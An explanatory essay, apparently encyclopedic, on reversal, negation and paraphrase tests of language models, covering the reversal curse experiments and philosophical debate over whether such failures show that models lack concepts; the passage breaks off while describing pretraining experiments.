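# Reversal, negation and paraphrase failures as tests of whether language models have concepts

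## What are the three tests, and what do they ask of a language model?

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of text. Reversal, negation and paraphrase tests check how a model answers when the tester turns a question round, puts "not" into it, or rewords it. Models sometimes get these altered questions wrong, and their errors have become evidence in a dispute over whether language models have concepts, such as *mother* or *capital*, or only a large and patchy stock of associations between words.

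All three tests can be applied to one fact, that the mother of the actor Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The forward question is "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", and the answer is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The reverse question is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", and the answer is Tom Cruise. The negated question is "Who is not Tom Cruise's mother?", and almost any name except Mary Lee Pfeiffer is correct. A paraphrase of the forward question could be "What is the name of the woman who gave birth to Tom Cruise?", and the answer should again be Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The forward and reverse questions come from *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Berglund, Tong and colleagues. Its title has become the usual name for the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that give B and ask for A.

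### How a fact gets into a model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the training method behind most current models, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher probability. Formally, the model treats the probability of a passage of L tokens as a product:

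p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_(L−1))

A left-to-right language model learns to predict each token from only the tokens before it, so Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) call the training signal "intrinsically directional" in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to produce the mother's name after the son's. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

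Pretraining is the first and by far the longest round of training, on web pages, books and reference works. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on text chosen for a purpose, most often to turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. Experimenters also use fine-tuning to teach a model an invented fact. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a commercial model's pretraining text named Cruise before or after his mother. But when Berglund and colleagues fine-tune a model on an invented sentence about Daphne Barrington, the director of a film that does not exist, they know what the model has seen about her and in which order.

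In-weights knowledge is what training stores in a model's parameters, and in-context information is what appears in its prompt. A tester who pastes "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into the prompt and then asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is testing something closer to reading comprehension than to memory. Jeon and colleagues treat reversing a fact from memory and reversing one from the prompt as separate problems. They use the term "reversal curse" only for the first, on the ground that the prompt won't always contain the relevant fact.

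Many recent models generate intermediate text before their final answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls any such text *thinking*, whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or the model's makers trained it to work that way. Thinking complicates a reversal test because a model can reach the right answer through forward questions. For example, a model that cannot directly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might list famous actors, name each one's mother, and stop at Cruise.

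Researchers commonly write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). The forward question asks for the object, and the reverse question asks for the subject. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the triplet the same, while a negated question asks for something that does not complete it. Calderon and colleagues, who take their facts from Wikipedia, instead describe a fact as a proposition about an ordered pair of entities, because the link between the two may be more complex than a single word like *mother* can express. They define the subject as whichever entity the source mentions first. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is therefore the forward question if the source says that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but the reverse question if it says that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise.

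### When the altered question has a right answer

An altered question needs its own answer key. BECEL, one of the benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024), includes versions of each item that are paraphrased, negated, or have the two input sentences swapped, each with its own correct label. Such keys are harder to write than they look, and an error in one makes a correct answer look like a failure.

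**Reversal.** The usual shorthand is that "A is B" implies "B is A". Berglund and colleagues base this on the symmetry of identity: if A = B, then B = A. The inference holds for "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" because the description fits exactly one person, and they wrote the descriptions of their invented celebrities to fit one individual each. It does not hold for "Fido is a dog", where "is" assigns a property that Fido shares with millions of other animals. A system that answered "Fido" whenever someone asked for a dog would be reversing a sentence that should not be reversed. Jeon and colleagues call this opposite error over-reversal.

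Most facts, such as who Cruise's mother is, are not identities. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) therefore gives a more general definition, in which a relation R is a set of ordered pairs (a, b) and its inverse R⁻¹ contains the same pairs flipped, so that aRb is true exactly when bR⁻¹a is. The inverse often needs a different word. In an example from *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" becomes "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith". Simply swapping "A is B" to "B is A" is the special case where the relation is symmetric, meaning it is its own inverse, like "is married to".

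Every relation has an inverse, so on this definition a true statement can always be reversed somehow, but the reversed question may have more than one right answer. Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, had four children: Cruise and his three sisters. "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child?" therefore has four correct answers, and a tester whose key lists only Tom Cruise would mark three of them wrong. Asking for her son instead leaves one correct answer. A reverse question with a one-name key is fair when the relation is one-to-one or when the wording allows only one answer.

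Grammar alone does not show which statements reverse. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) discusses a rule from an earlier test that "X is more Y than Z" implies "Z is less Y than X". The rule works for "Anne is more cheerful than Bob", but people don't apply it to "Anne is more cheerful than careful", which has the same form. The paper also compares "The girl loves mosquitoes" with "Mosquitoes love the girl", where the swap changes both the claim and the meaning of "love".

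**Negation.** Negating a sentence should change the answer in a definite way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes negation as a relation between expressions whose meanings are in some way opposed. There are different kinds of opposition. Cruise has two older sisters and one younger, so "All of Cruise's sisters are older than he is" and "None of Cruise's sisters is older than he is" are both false. These sentences are contraries, which means they can both be false but cannot both be true. The plain denial of the first sentence, "Not all of Cruise's sisters are older than he is", is true. A test in which negation should flip the truth value needs a plain denial like this one.

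An open question has many right answers once it is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" A good answer must name a place other than Madrid but of the same category, such as Paris. They check first whether the model's answer changes, and then whether the new answer is still of the right type. Some of their questions rely on knowledge stored in the model's weights, and others come with a supporting text or picture.

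They accept a negated question only if it is grammatical, has one clear reading, and negates the whole proposition of the original. Of the 126,756 pairs they constructed, 105,048 met these criteria. Few pairs failed on grammar, about 5 per cent were ambiguous, and about 17 per cent did not negate the whole proposition. Substitutes for "not" can add other meanings. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" can sound like a question about all of history. Awkwardly, the language model that sorted the pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also one of the models whose handling of negation they test.

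The number of right answers also matters in the negation test. If a model names one sister when asked "Who is Tom Cruise's sister?" and another when asked "Who is not Tom Cruise's sister?", it has changed its answer but is still wrong. Yoon and colleagues kept only questions with exactly one answer in the part of their material about worlds of invented people, so a model could not switch from one right answer to another.

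A further difficulty is that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be relevant, as Weissweiler and colleagues stress. On hearing "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed", they look for a sense in which both halves could be true (perhaps his doctors disagree). Hardly anyone has a reason to ask who is not Tom Cruise's mother, so a charitable listener might take the "not" for a typo and answer the question without it. A model trained on human conversation might do the same. Clear instructions make that less likely, though they may not rule it out.

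In the **paraphrase** test, rewording a prompt should not change the model's answer. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) requires equivalent outputs for prompts that paraphrase each other. The outputs can be worded differently, since "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Her name was Mary Lee Pfeiffer" are the same answer. The method therefore replaces exact word matching with a function that checks whether two outputs agree in meaning.

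Paraphrase consistency, in its simplest version, is the share of pairs of equivalent wordings for which a model gives the same answer. Four wordings of a question make six pairs. If the model answers "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to three of the wordings and gives some other name for the fourth, three of the six pairs agree and the consistency is 50 per cent. The score does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that gave the same wrong name all four times would score 100 per cent.

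Whether two wordings are equivalent can depend on the fact in question. "Mother" and "the woman who gave birth to" pick out the same person for Tom Cruise, but different people for many adopted children. Other rewordings change what the question presupposes. "Which actress is Tom Cruise's mother?" presupposes that she acted, but she was a special education teacher, so a good reply gives her name and corrects the question. Some rewordings also require an extra fact. "Who is the mother of Thomas Cruise Mapother IV?" has the same answer as the original question, but only someone who knows Cruise's birth name can see that, so a wrong answer may come from a missing fact rather than from sensitivity to wording.

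### What a wrong answer can mean

A model that names the wrong man as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, even when the question is fair, may not have stored the fact. The training text may never have mentioned her, or mentioned her too rarely for anything about her to stay in the parameters. The model may also have stored the fact but fail to produce it in response to this question. Calderon and colleagues, whose title likens these two cases to empty shelves and lost keys, call storing a fact *encoding* and producing it when asked *recall*. They point out that counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish a failure of encoding from a failure of recall. A third possibility is that the model lacks a concept that the question uses. To have the concept *mother* is to have the ability or mental state that lets a thinker use that notion in thought. One might suspect that a system lacks this concept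 if it links one name to another without grasping that a man is his mother's son.

These readings imply different results on further questions. If nothing about the fact is stored, the model should fail the forward question too, and changing the prompt should help only through luck or inference from other facts. If the fact is stored and only recall has failed, some other prompt should succeed. Calderon and colleagues look for such a prompt by giving a model the source text up to the point where the missing name would come and having it continue. If the model lacks the concept *mother*, it should also have trouble with other mothers and sons, including when the prompt supplies the fact and no recall is needed.

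The distinction between "not stored" and "not retrieved" is not always sharp. A model's parameters might link Tom Cruise to his mother but not link her back to him. We could say that the model stored the fact but can't retrieve it from his mother's name, or that it stored only half of the fact. We can't tell from the model's answer alone which description is better.

Some wrong answers fit none of the three readings. Berglund and colleagues mention that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 may have had fine-tuning that discourages it from sharing information about individuals. If so, a refusal to name someone's child would result from that fine-tuning. They also note that training rewards a model for predicting what people would write, whether or not it is true, so a model could in principle have inferred that "B is A" and still not produce it when prompted.

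The three tests also examine different concepts. Reversing the Cruise fact tests the model's grasp of *mother* and *son*, and negating it tests *not*. A paraphrase tests whichever expression the tester replaced, which may vary between items, so a low consistency score does not by itself show which concept the model may lack. How far any of these failures counts against a model's having the concept depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

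## Does having a concept require passing these tests?

Philosophers developed the main accounts of concepts with people in mind, so what those accounts imply for the three tests is not obvious and depends largely on which ability is at issue. A person may be able to entertain a thought without being able to infer it from anything she believes, and she may be able to infer it from a sentence in front of her without being able to recall it a week later. Accounts of concepts mostly concern entertaining and inferring, whereas a reversal test on a fact from training also depends heavily on recall.

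### What each account asks of a thinker

The best-known condition on having concepts is the *generality constraint*, from the philosopher Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and that b is F, c is F and so on. So a child who can think that Anna is happy and that Ben is tired must also be able to think that Anna is tired. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists hold that something must recombine freely in this way to be a concept.

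As Clapp and Duhau show in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Evans left open what sort of ability his constraint requires, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many recombinations a thinker must manage. With strict answers to all three questions, ordinary people may well fail the constraint, and with lax answers it becomes trivial. On any reading, though, a thinker can entertain a thought without believing it. A system that can think that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother must be able to think that she is somebody else's mother, but it need not know who her children are. Even if a model cannot name her son from memory, its ability to follow a short story in which she has a son called Tom is the kind of evidence that matters for the constraint.

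Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim in 1988, which Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) restate in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. A person can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" exactly to the extent that she can understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this *systematicity* and held that it is true of all minds. It doesn't rule out the reversal curse, because the two sentences describe different events, and one can be true when the other is false. A reverse question is about the same fact as the original statement. A model could therefore fail every reverse question about its training data and still understand both sentences about Ann.

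Systematicity also applies to inference. A symbolic system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), a relation with three terms. It infers that someone introduced Bill to Claire, or ∃x I(x, b, c), by replacing a with a variable, and the same operation works whoever made the introduction. By this standard, a system that infers "B is A's child" from "A is B's mother" for some names should do so for all names, at least when it is given the first sentence.

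Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) identifies each concept by its *possession condition*, a statement of what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept *and*, for example, a thinker must find the inference from "P and Q" to "P" compelling without needing a further reason. A similar condition for *not* would require her to see that a statement and its plain denial cannot both be true, and one for *mother* might include the inference from "A is B's mother" to "B is A's child". Peacocke also draws fine distinctions between concepts. He treats *now* and *six o'clock* as different concepts even at six o'clock, because a thinker can wonder whether it is six yet. A paraphrase that is not obviously equivalent may therefore introduce a new concept, and a thinker could have the original concept and still miss the equivalence.

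Inferential-role theorists go further and hold that a concept's content consists in its place in a network of inferences. Robert Brandom, who defends such a view in *Making It Explicit* (1994), contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. The person knows that whatever is red is coloured and isn't green, while the parrot infers nothing. The tests come closest to being requirements on this view. It implies that someone who accepts that Mary is Tom's mother but sees no reason to accept that Tom is Mary's child lacks the concept *mother*, and that someone who treats "P" and "not P" alike lacks the concept *not*.

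Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, asks which inferences someone must make to have a concept. If all of them count, two people who disagree about anything to do with mothers have different concepts of a mother. Almost everybody has some odd beliefs about almost everything, so nobody would share a concept with anybody. If only some inferences count, the theorist needs a principle for choosing them, and Fodor argues that no one has found one. The inference from mother to child is about as good a candidate as there could be, so his objection is weaker here than for, say, the inference from being an adult tree to being taller than an inch.

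On Fodor's own view, *conceptual atomism*, having a concept doesn't require making any particular inference. To have the concept *dog* is to be able to think about dogs *as such*, that is, as dogs and not merely as Granny's favourite animals. A thinker could therefore have the concept *mother* without ever inferring that mothers have children, and having it wouldn't require passing any of the three tests. The tests might still be useful evidence, because a tester can judge only from behaviour whether a system is thinking about mothers or just producing the word. Fodor did believe that thought is systematic, but he took this to show something about how thoughts are built out of concepts and didn't include it in his definition of having one.

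The theory of *mental files*, which François Recanati and others have developed, comes closest to requiring success on paraphrase tests. On this account, a thinker keeps something like a folder on each individual she can think about, and puts into it whatever she takes to be true of that individual. If the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and the description "Tom Cruise's mother" are in the same file, what she learns under the name should be available when someone uses the description. The theory less clearly requires success on reversal tests, because she could write "mother: Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in her file on Cruise without ever opening a file on Pfeiffer.

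| Account | Reversal | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans's generality constraint | Must be able to entertain the answer to the reverse question; need not recall it | Must be able to entertain the denial, if she has *not* | No requirement |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity | Must understand the sentence with the names swapped (a different claim); steps from mother to child must not depend on the names | Must treat "not" alike in sentences of the same form | No requirement |
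| Peacocke's possession conditions | Arguably, as a step from a premise she has | Yes, for *not* | Only where both wordings express the same concepts |
| Inferential-role views (Brandom) | Yes, as a step from a premise she accepts | Yes, for *not* | Yes, where the equivalence belongs to the concept's role |
| Fodor's atomism | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Mental files | Only if she has files on both people and enters the fact in each | No requirement | Yes, for names and descriptions in one file |

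### The argument from a wrong answer to a missing concept

People who take these failures as proof that models lack concepts rarely set out their reasoning in full. It might go like this:

1. A model answers a question correctly and gives a wrong answer to a fair reversal, negation or paraphrase of it.
2. The wrong answer shows that the model lacks an ability, and not that something kept it from using an ability it has.
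3. Any thinker with the concepts in the question would have that ability.
4. So the model lacks at least one of the concepts in the question.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the test and the model. It often holds for the reversal curse, for example.

Premise 2 faces a problem because competence, what a system is able to do, differs from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that performance can mislead about competence in either direction. A model may pass a test because its training data contained it, and may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. This is also true of people. Goodale and Mascarenhas remark that someone who has had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill may respond differently to two sentences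 that differ only in their names. Failures on reversal tests may well be failures of memory, as when a man has the concept *son* but can't think of the name of his neighbour's son.

A tester can remove the need for memory by putting the fact in the prompt. In an example from *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (Lenci, 2023), Lenci told ChatGPT in January 2023 that John was richer than Mary, and that Mark had more money than Mary but less than John. He then asked whether John was richer than Mark, and ChatGPT said yes. To reach that answer by reasoning, one has to reverse "Mark has less than John" and treat "is richer" and "has more money" as equivalent. One right answer to a yes-or-no question proves little, and Lenci concludes that such systems lack key inferential skills. Repeated failures at problems like this one, with many different names, would support premise 2.

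Whether premise 3 is true depends on which ability it refers to. If it means concluding that Tom is Mary's child from the statement that Mary is Tom's mother, inferential-role theorists accept the premise and Peacocke plausibly would too. If it means producing Tom Cruise's name from memory on seeing his mother's, none of the accounts supports the premise. (One could define *knowing* a fact so that it requires success across wordings, but that would be a condition on knowledge, not on having a concept.) The argument fails if someone supports premises 1 and 2 with evidence about recall and premise 3 with a theory about inference, because "that ability" then means different things in different premises.

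Even a sound version would leave open which concept is missing. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son but does well on hundreds of other mothers and sons doesn't lack the concept *mother*, but it might lack a concept of Pfeiffer. Evans defended what he called Russell's Principle, that to think about a particular object a person must be able to tell it apart from everything else, for example by perceiving it, recognising it or knowing some fact that is true of it alone. Grush (2018) explains in *Understanding Evans* that Evans kept this separate from the use of names. A speaker can pick up a name from others and use it to refer to someone without being able to think about that person at all. A model that produces "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", and can do nothing else with the name, might be in that position. If so, it would lack a concept, though this would be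 a far smaller gap than lacking *mother*.

### Rational thinkers who would fail

Some people fail a version of the paraphrase test without any fault in their concepts or reasoning. Philosophers call these *Frege cases*, after the logician Gottlob Frege. For example, someone may accept that Hesperus is visible in the evening and deny that Phosphorus is, although both are names for Venus. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans, Gareth (1946–80)* (1998) describes Frege's notion of *sense* as a conception of content that answers to the idea of rationality. Since a rational person can accept one of these sentences and reject the other, the sentences differ in sense even though they are about the same planet. A tester who swapped the names would mark this person as inconsistent, when they only don't know that both names refer to the same planet.

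Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) describes a harder case. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, and comes to believe what he expresses by saying "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without using translations, and starts to say "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that London is the city he used to call Londres. "London is pretty" is the standard translation of his French sentence, so he accepts a sentence and denies an ordinary rewording of it. Logic alone would not reveal the conflict to him. Kripke left open what Pierre believes about London, but it would be strange to conclude that Pierre lacks the concept *pretty*.

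Frege cases like Pierre's limit the demand for consistency without removing it. Pierre has an excuse because he learned about one city in two ways without learning that it was the same city. A model has no such excuse if it states that two names belong to the same person but gives conflicting answers depending on which name is used. Frege cases also don't help explain why a model would repeat its answer after a tester adds "not", since the names in the question stay the same.

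In 1978, Stephen Stich described a different kind of gap. People have information that guides their behavior but that they can't combine with their beliefs. A speaker's grasp of English grammar may include a rule that she cannot state. Suppose she comes to believe that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that he is, even though her mind already contains the rule. Stich called such states *subdoxastic* and denied that they are beliefs, partly because they are so isolated from inference. If a model's link from Cruise to his mother is isolated in the same way, then by Stich's reasoning the model does not believe that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother. It could still have the concept *mother* and use it in other thoughts.

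Concept possession may also come in degrees. A four-year-old may know who her mother is but deny that her grandmother is anybody's mother, and most of us would still credit her with some grasp of the concept. As Clapp and Duhau point out, Evans conceded that his constraint may be an ideal to which human thought only roughly conforms, and Dickie's *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version of it. It is unclear how to place a language model on such a scale. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, a scale based on how children develop may not fit these models.

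### Does the systematicity challenge still stand?

A critic of language models could set aside individual wrong answers and ask why a system with concepts would ever answer so unevenly. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a similar challenge in 1988 against *connectionism*, the attempt to model the mind with artificial neural networks, which include language models. They argued that nothing about networks as such explains why a mind that can think aRb can also think bRa, though they did not deny that a network could behave systematically.

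Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the complaint with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A program could store these as a list and handle them perfectly, but nothing in the list would explain why there should be four sentences and not three. A system that breaks each sentence into two terms and a relation gets all four automatically. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's chief opponents, agreed that it takes considerable ingenuity to make a network do what a symbolic system does automatically. So even a model that passed every reversal, negation and paraphrase test would not fully answer the challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn would still want to know why it passed.

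Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on many tiny artificial languages. Some nonsense words stood for coloured discs, and others were instructions, such as to repeat the preceding disc three times. To test the network, they gave it a few examples from a new language and then a longer string to interpret. One colour word had appeared in the examples only on its own, so the network had to combine it with the instructions for the first time. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly systematic.

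Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that network on 100 random strings, generated with Lake and Baroni's own code, and tried each string with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 of the strings right under every pairing, 24 under some and 25 under none. It often failed on a string that differed in only one position from a string that Lake and Baroni had reported as a success. Its accuracy on the harder string was 62 per cent when green was the colour that had appeared only on its own, and 16 per cent when yellow was. Shuffling the examples raised these scores to 73 and 41 per cent, although the order of the examples should not matter.

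The network had more trouble with new instructions. In training it had seen rules that produced between two and eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained fresh networks without rules of length four, the networks could not reliably generalize from lengths three and five to four. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do this easily, which seems right, but they did not test people.

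These results are good evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim. They are weaker evidence about today's commercial models, because the network was built for this one task and has a fixed vocabulary of nonsense words and colours. Millière and Buckner report mixed results for transformers more generally. On artificial test sets, transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence structures and very bad at handling new structures, but later work suggests that quirks of the test sets caused part of the failure. They think much depends on whether the models are compared with an ideal symbolic system or with real people, who are sometimes unsystematic themselves.

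Human language itself may not meet the strict standard. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, takes the claim that language is systematic to mean that words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence, and collects counterexamples. We say "John put his gear down" but not "John stowed his gear down", and "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book". Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters can answer that anyone who understands the good sentences can also understand the bad ones. Johnson grants that an ungrammatical sentence may have a clear meaning, so his examples are stronger evidence against the systematicity of grammar than against that of thought, although he argues that the claim about thought faces similar problems.

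Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, treat systematicity as a matter of degree. In a programming language, each symbol contributes nearly the same meaning everywhere. In English, the meanings of many words shift with context, but those of grammatical words such as "all", "some" and "not" hardly vary. A reader can see that "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "Some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what a Jabberwock is. Goodwin and colleagues trained several types of pre-transformer network on an artificial language with both kinds of word. Some networks scored very high on ordinary test items but still did not give the grammatical words a consistent meaning. If Goodwin and colleagues are right about English, inconsistent handling of "not" is stronger evidence of a missing concept than inconsistent handling of "mother".

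### What "shared" adds

Whether a model has *our* concepts is a separate question from whether it has concepts at all, and on some views an easier one. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so he is mistaken, but he accepts his doctor's correction, and the two have been talking about the same disease all along. According to *social externalism*, which Burge and Hilary Putnam developed, the patient's concept gets its content partly from how his community uses the word. *Communicating Content* makes the related point that speakers may share a concept while accepting quite different descriptions of what it applies to. A model that fails to reverse a fact about mothers could therefore have the concept of a mother and only lack a belief about mothers.

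Patrick Butlin applied this view to machines in 2021, arguing that what an internal state represents depends on what the whole system is for. The function of a medical chatbot is to diagnose patients, so its states could represent skin and rashes, and its deference to human usage could give them the same content as our concepts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had only the function of continuing text, so its states represented words. Butlin still required recombination, so a chatbot that could represent red skin and a green plant would also have to be able to represent green skin and a red plant.

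Butlin's critics mostly dispute his verdict on language models. Millière and Buckner cite a reply by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that later training on human preferences can give a model's internal states a function that concerns the world. Current chatbots have had such training, so Butlin's remarks about GPT-3 don't automatically apply to them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue instead that a model's words can refer to things through the chain of past uses linking those words to the things, as long as the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Gary Ostertag objects that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything.

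Evans would add that a system can refer to something without being able to think about it. But if either of these defences shows that language models have concepts with public content, then a model could share the concept *mother* with the people it talks to even if it fails a reversal test. Passing every test wouldn't guarantee that a system shares the concept, because it could still have the wrong history or function.

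## What happens when a model is asked a fact in reverse?

The reversal curse affects facts that a model learned in training. Models can usually reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. This success has had less attention than the failure, which became famous in 2023, but it bears more directly on whether models have concepts.

### Invented facts learned in one order

Berglund and colleagues ran three experiments. For the first, they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions of them, and divided the results into three sets of 30. In one set the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that a fact stated in one order tends to appear in the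 other too. With 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order it appeared in, this made 3,600 short training documents.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and then asked about the one-order facts in wordings it had not seen. When the question followed the trained order, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of questions about description-first facts and the right description for 50.0 per cent of questions about name-first facts. (The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.) When the question reversed the trained order, the scores were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively.

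A model could score zero even if training had made "Daphne Barrington" a little more likely after a description of her film, as long as the name wasn't the model's first choice. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong name from the training documents. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, each trained three times, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. The wrong name was slightly more likely in 11 of them, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

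Training on paraphrases and showing some facts in both orders did not remove the effect. Meta's Llama-1 models, released in 2023, failed in the same way. With 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9 per cent on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in reverse.

The linguistics blog Language Log discussed the paper by Berglund and colleagues that September. One reader defended the models' behaviour as proper caution, since many sentences with "is" cannot be reversed. Other readers replied that the invented sentences refer to *the* composer of a piece, which implies that only one person fits. GPT-3's probabilities also count against the caution theory. A cautious model that had learned the link would still assign Daphne Barrington a higher probability than a random stranger of being her film's director, and GPT-3 did not.

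Another experiment used instructions instead of facts, so its result doesn't depend on the meaning of "is". Llama-1 models learned 1,100 instructions, either in the form "Answer *this question* with *this answer*" or in the form "Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*". For example, the answer to "What was your favorite book as a child?" was *Charlotte's Web*. For 1,000 of the instructions, the training text also showed the question followed by its answer, so the models could learn to carry out such instructions. On the other 100, they gave the required answer more than 80 per cent of the time when the instruction put the question first, and less than 7 per cent of the time when it put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attributed even those few successes to chance. Since the two forms mean the same thing, the models failed a kind of paraphrase test as well as a reversal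 test.

### Real celebrities and their parents

The remaining experiment, with real people, is the best known and the hardest to interpret. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their mothers and fathers were. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked it to name a child. By the count in their main text, it named the celebrity for 33 per cent of the pairs.

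The caption to one of the paper's charts gives the same score as 28 per cent, probably because it was counted differently. The researchers asked each reverse question ten times, because many of the parents have other children whom GPT-4 might name instead. The 33 per cent figure counts a pair as correct if GPT-4 succeeded at least once in ten tries. In the chart, the score for the older GPT-3.5 is an average over ten tries, and the 28 per cent for GPT-4 appears to be one too, although the researchers do not say so outright. If both figures come from the same answers, GPT-4 was right about 85 per cent of the time on the pairs that it ever got right. That would mean it either produced the celebrity's name fairly reliably or never produced it, so further tries would have added little.

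The way the pairs were selected exaggerates the gap. A pair entered the test only if GPT-4 had already answered the forward question correctly, so the forward score on the 1,573 pairs is 100 per cent by construction, and the test excludes every pair on which GPT-4 might have done better in reverse. But the selection can't explain the whole gap. A thousand celebrities make 2,000 questions about a mother or father, so the selection removed about 427 pairs. Even if GPT-4 could have named the celebrity in every one of those, its reverse score over all 2,000 would have been about 47 per cent, compared with 79 per cent forwards.

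Fame is a more serious problem. People write far more about Tom Cruise than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and when they mention her it is usually in a passage about him. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training text contains few sentences in which the parent comes before the celebrity. If so, the result supports the reversal curse, since a system that learned both directions from either order would be unaffected by this imbalance. But the parents' names are also rare, and a model may learn little about a rare name whatever the order of the sentences. The experiment did not separate the two explanations, which could be done by asking GPT-4 forward questions about the parents, such as where Pfeiffer was born. If it could answer those and still not name her son, rarity would be a poor explanation.

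The prompt may have lowered the reverse score too. Berglund and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" where the answer was unknown, and included an example of such a reply. They acknowledge that a slightly different prompt might have produced a better score. To check whether GPT-4 was only withholding personal information because of its fine-tuning, they also tested Llama-1 models without such fine-tuning, and these too were much better at naming parents than children. They call their conclusions tentative, which seems right. The experiment shows a real difference between two kinds of question about the same pairs of people, but only the experiments with invented material show that order alone can produce such a difference.

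### Does pretraining have the same effect?

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand short sentences is not much like pretraining, and a model might learn facts more flexibly if they were in its training data from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Every biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. For half of the people, the training data also included reverse questions with their answers, such as a request for the name of the person born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton. The models were then tested on reverse questions about the other half.

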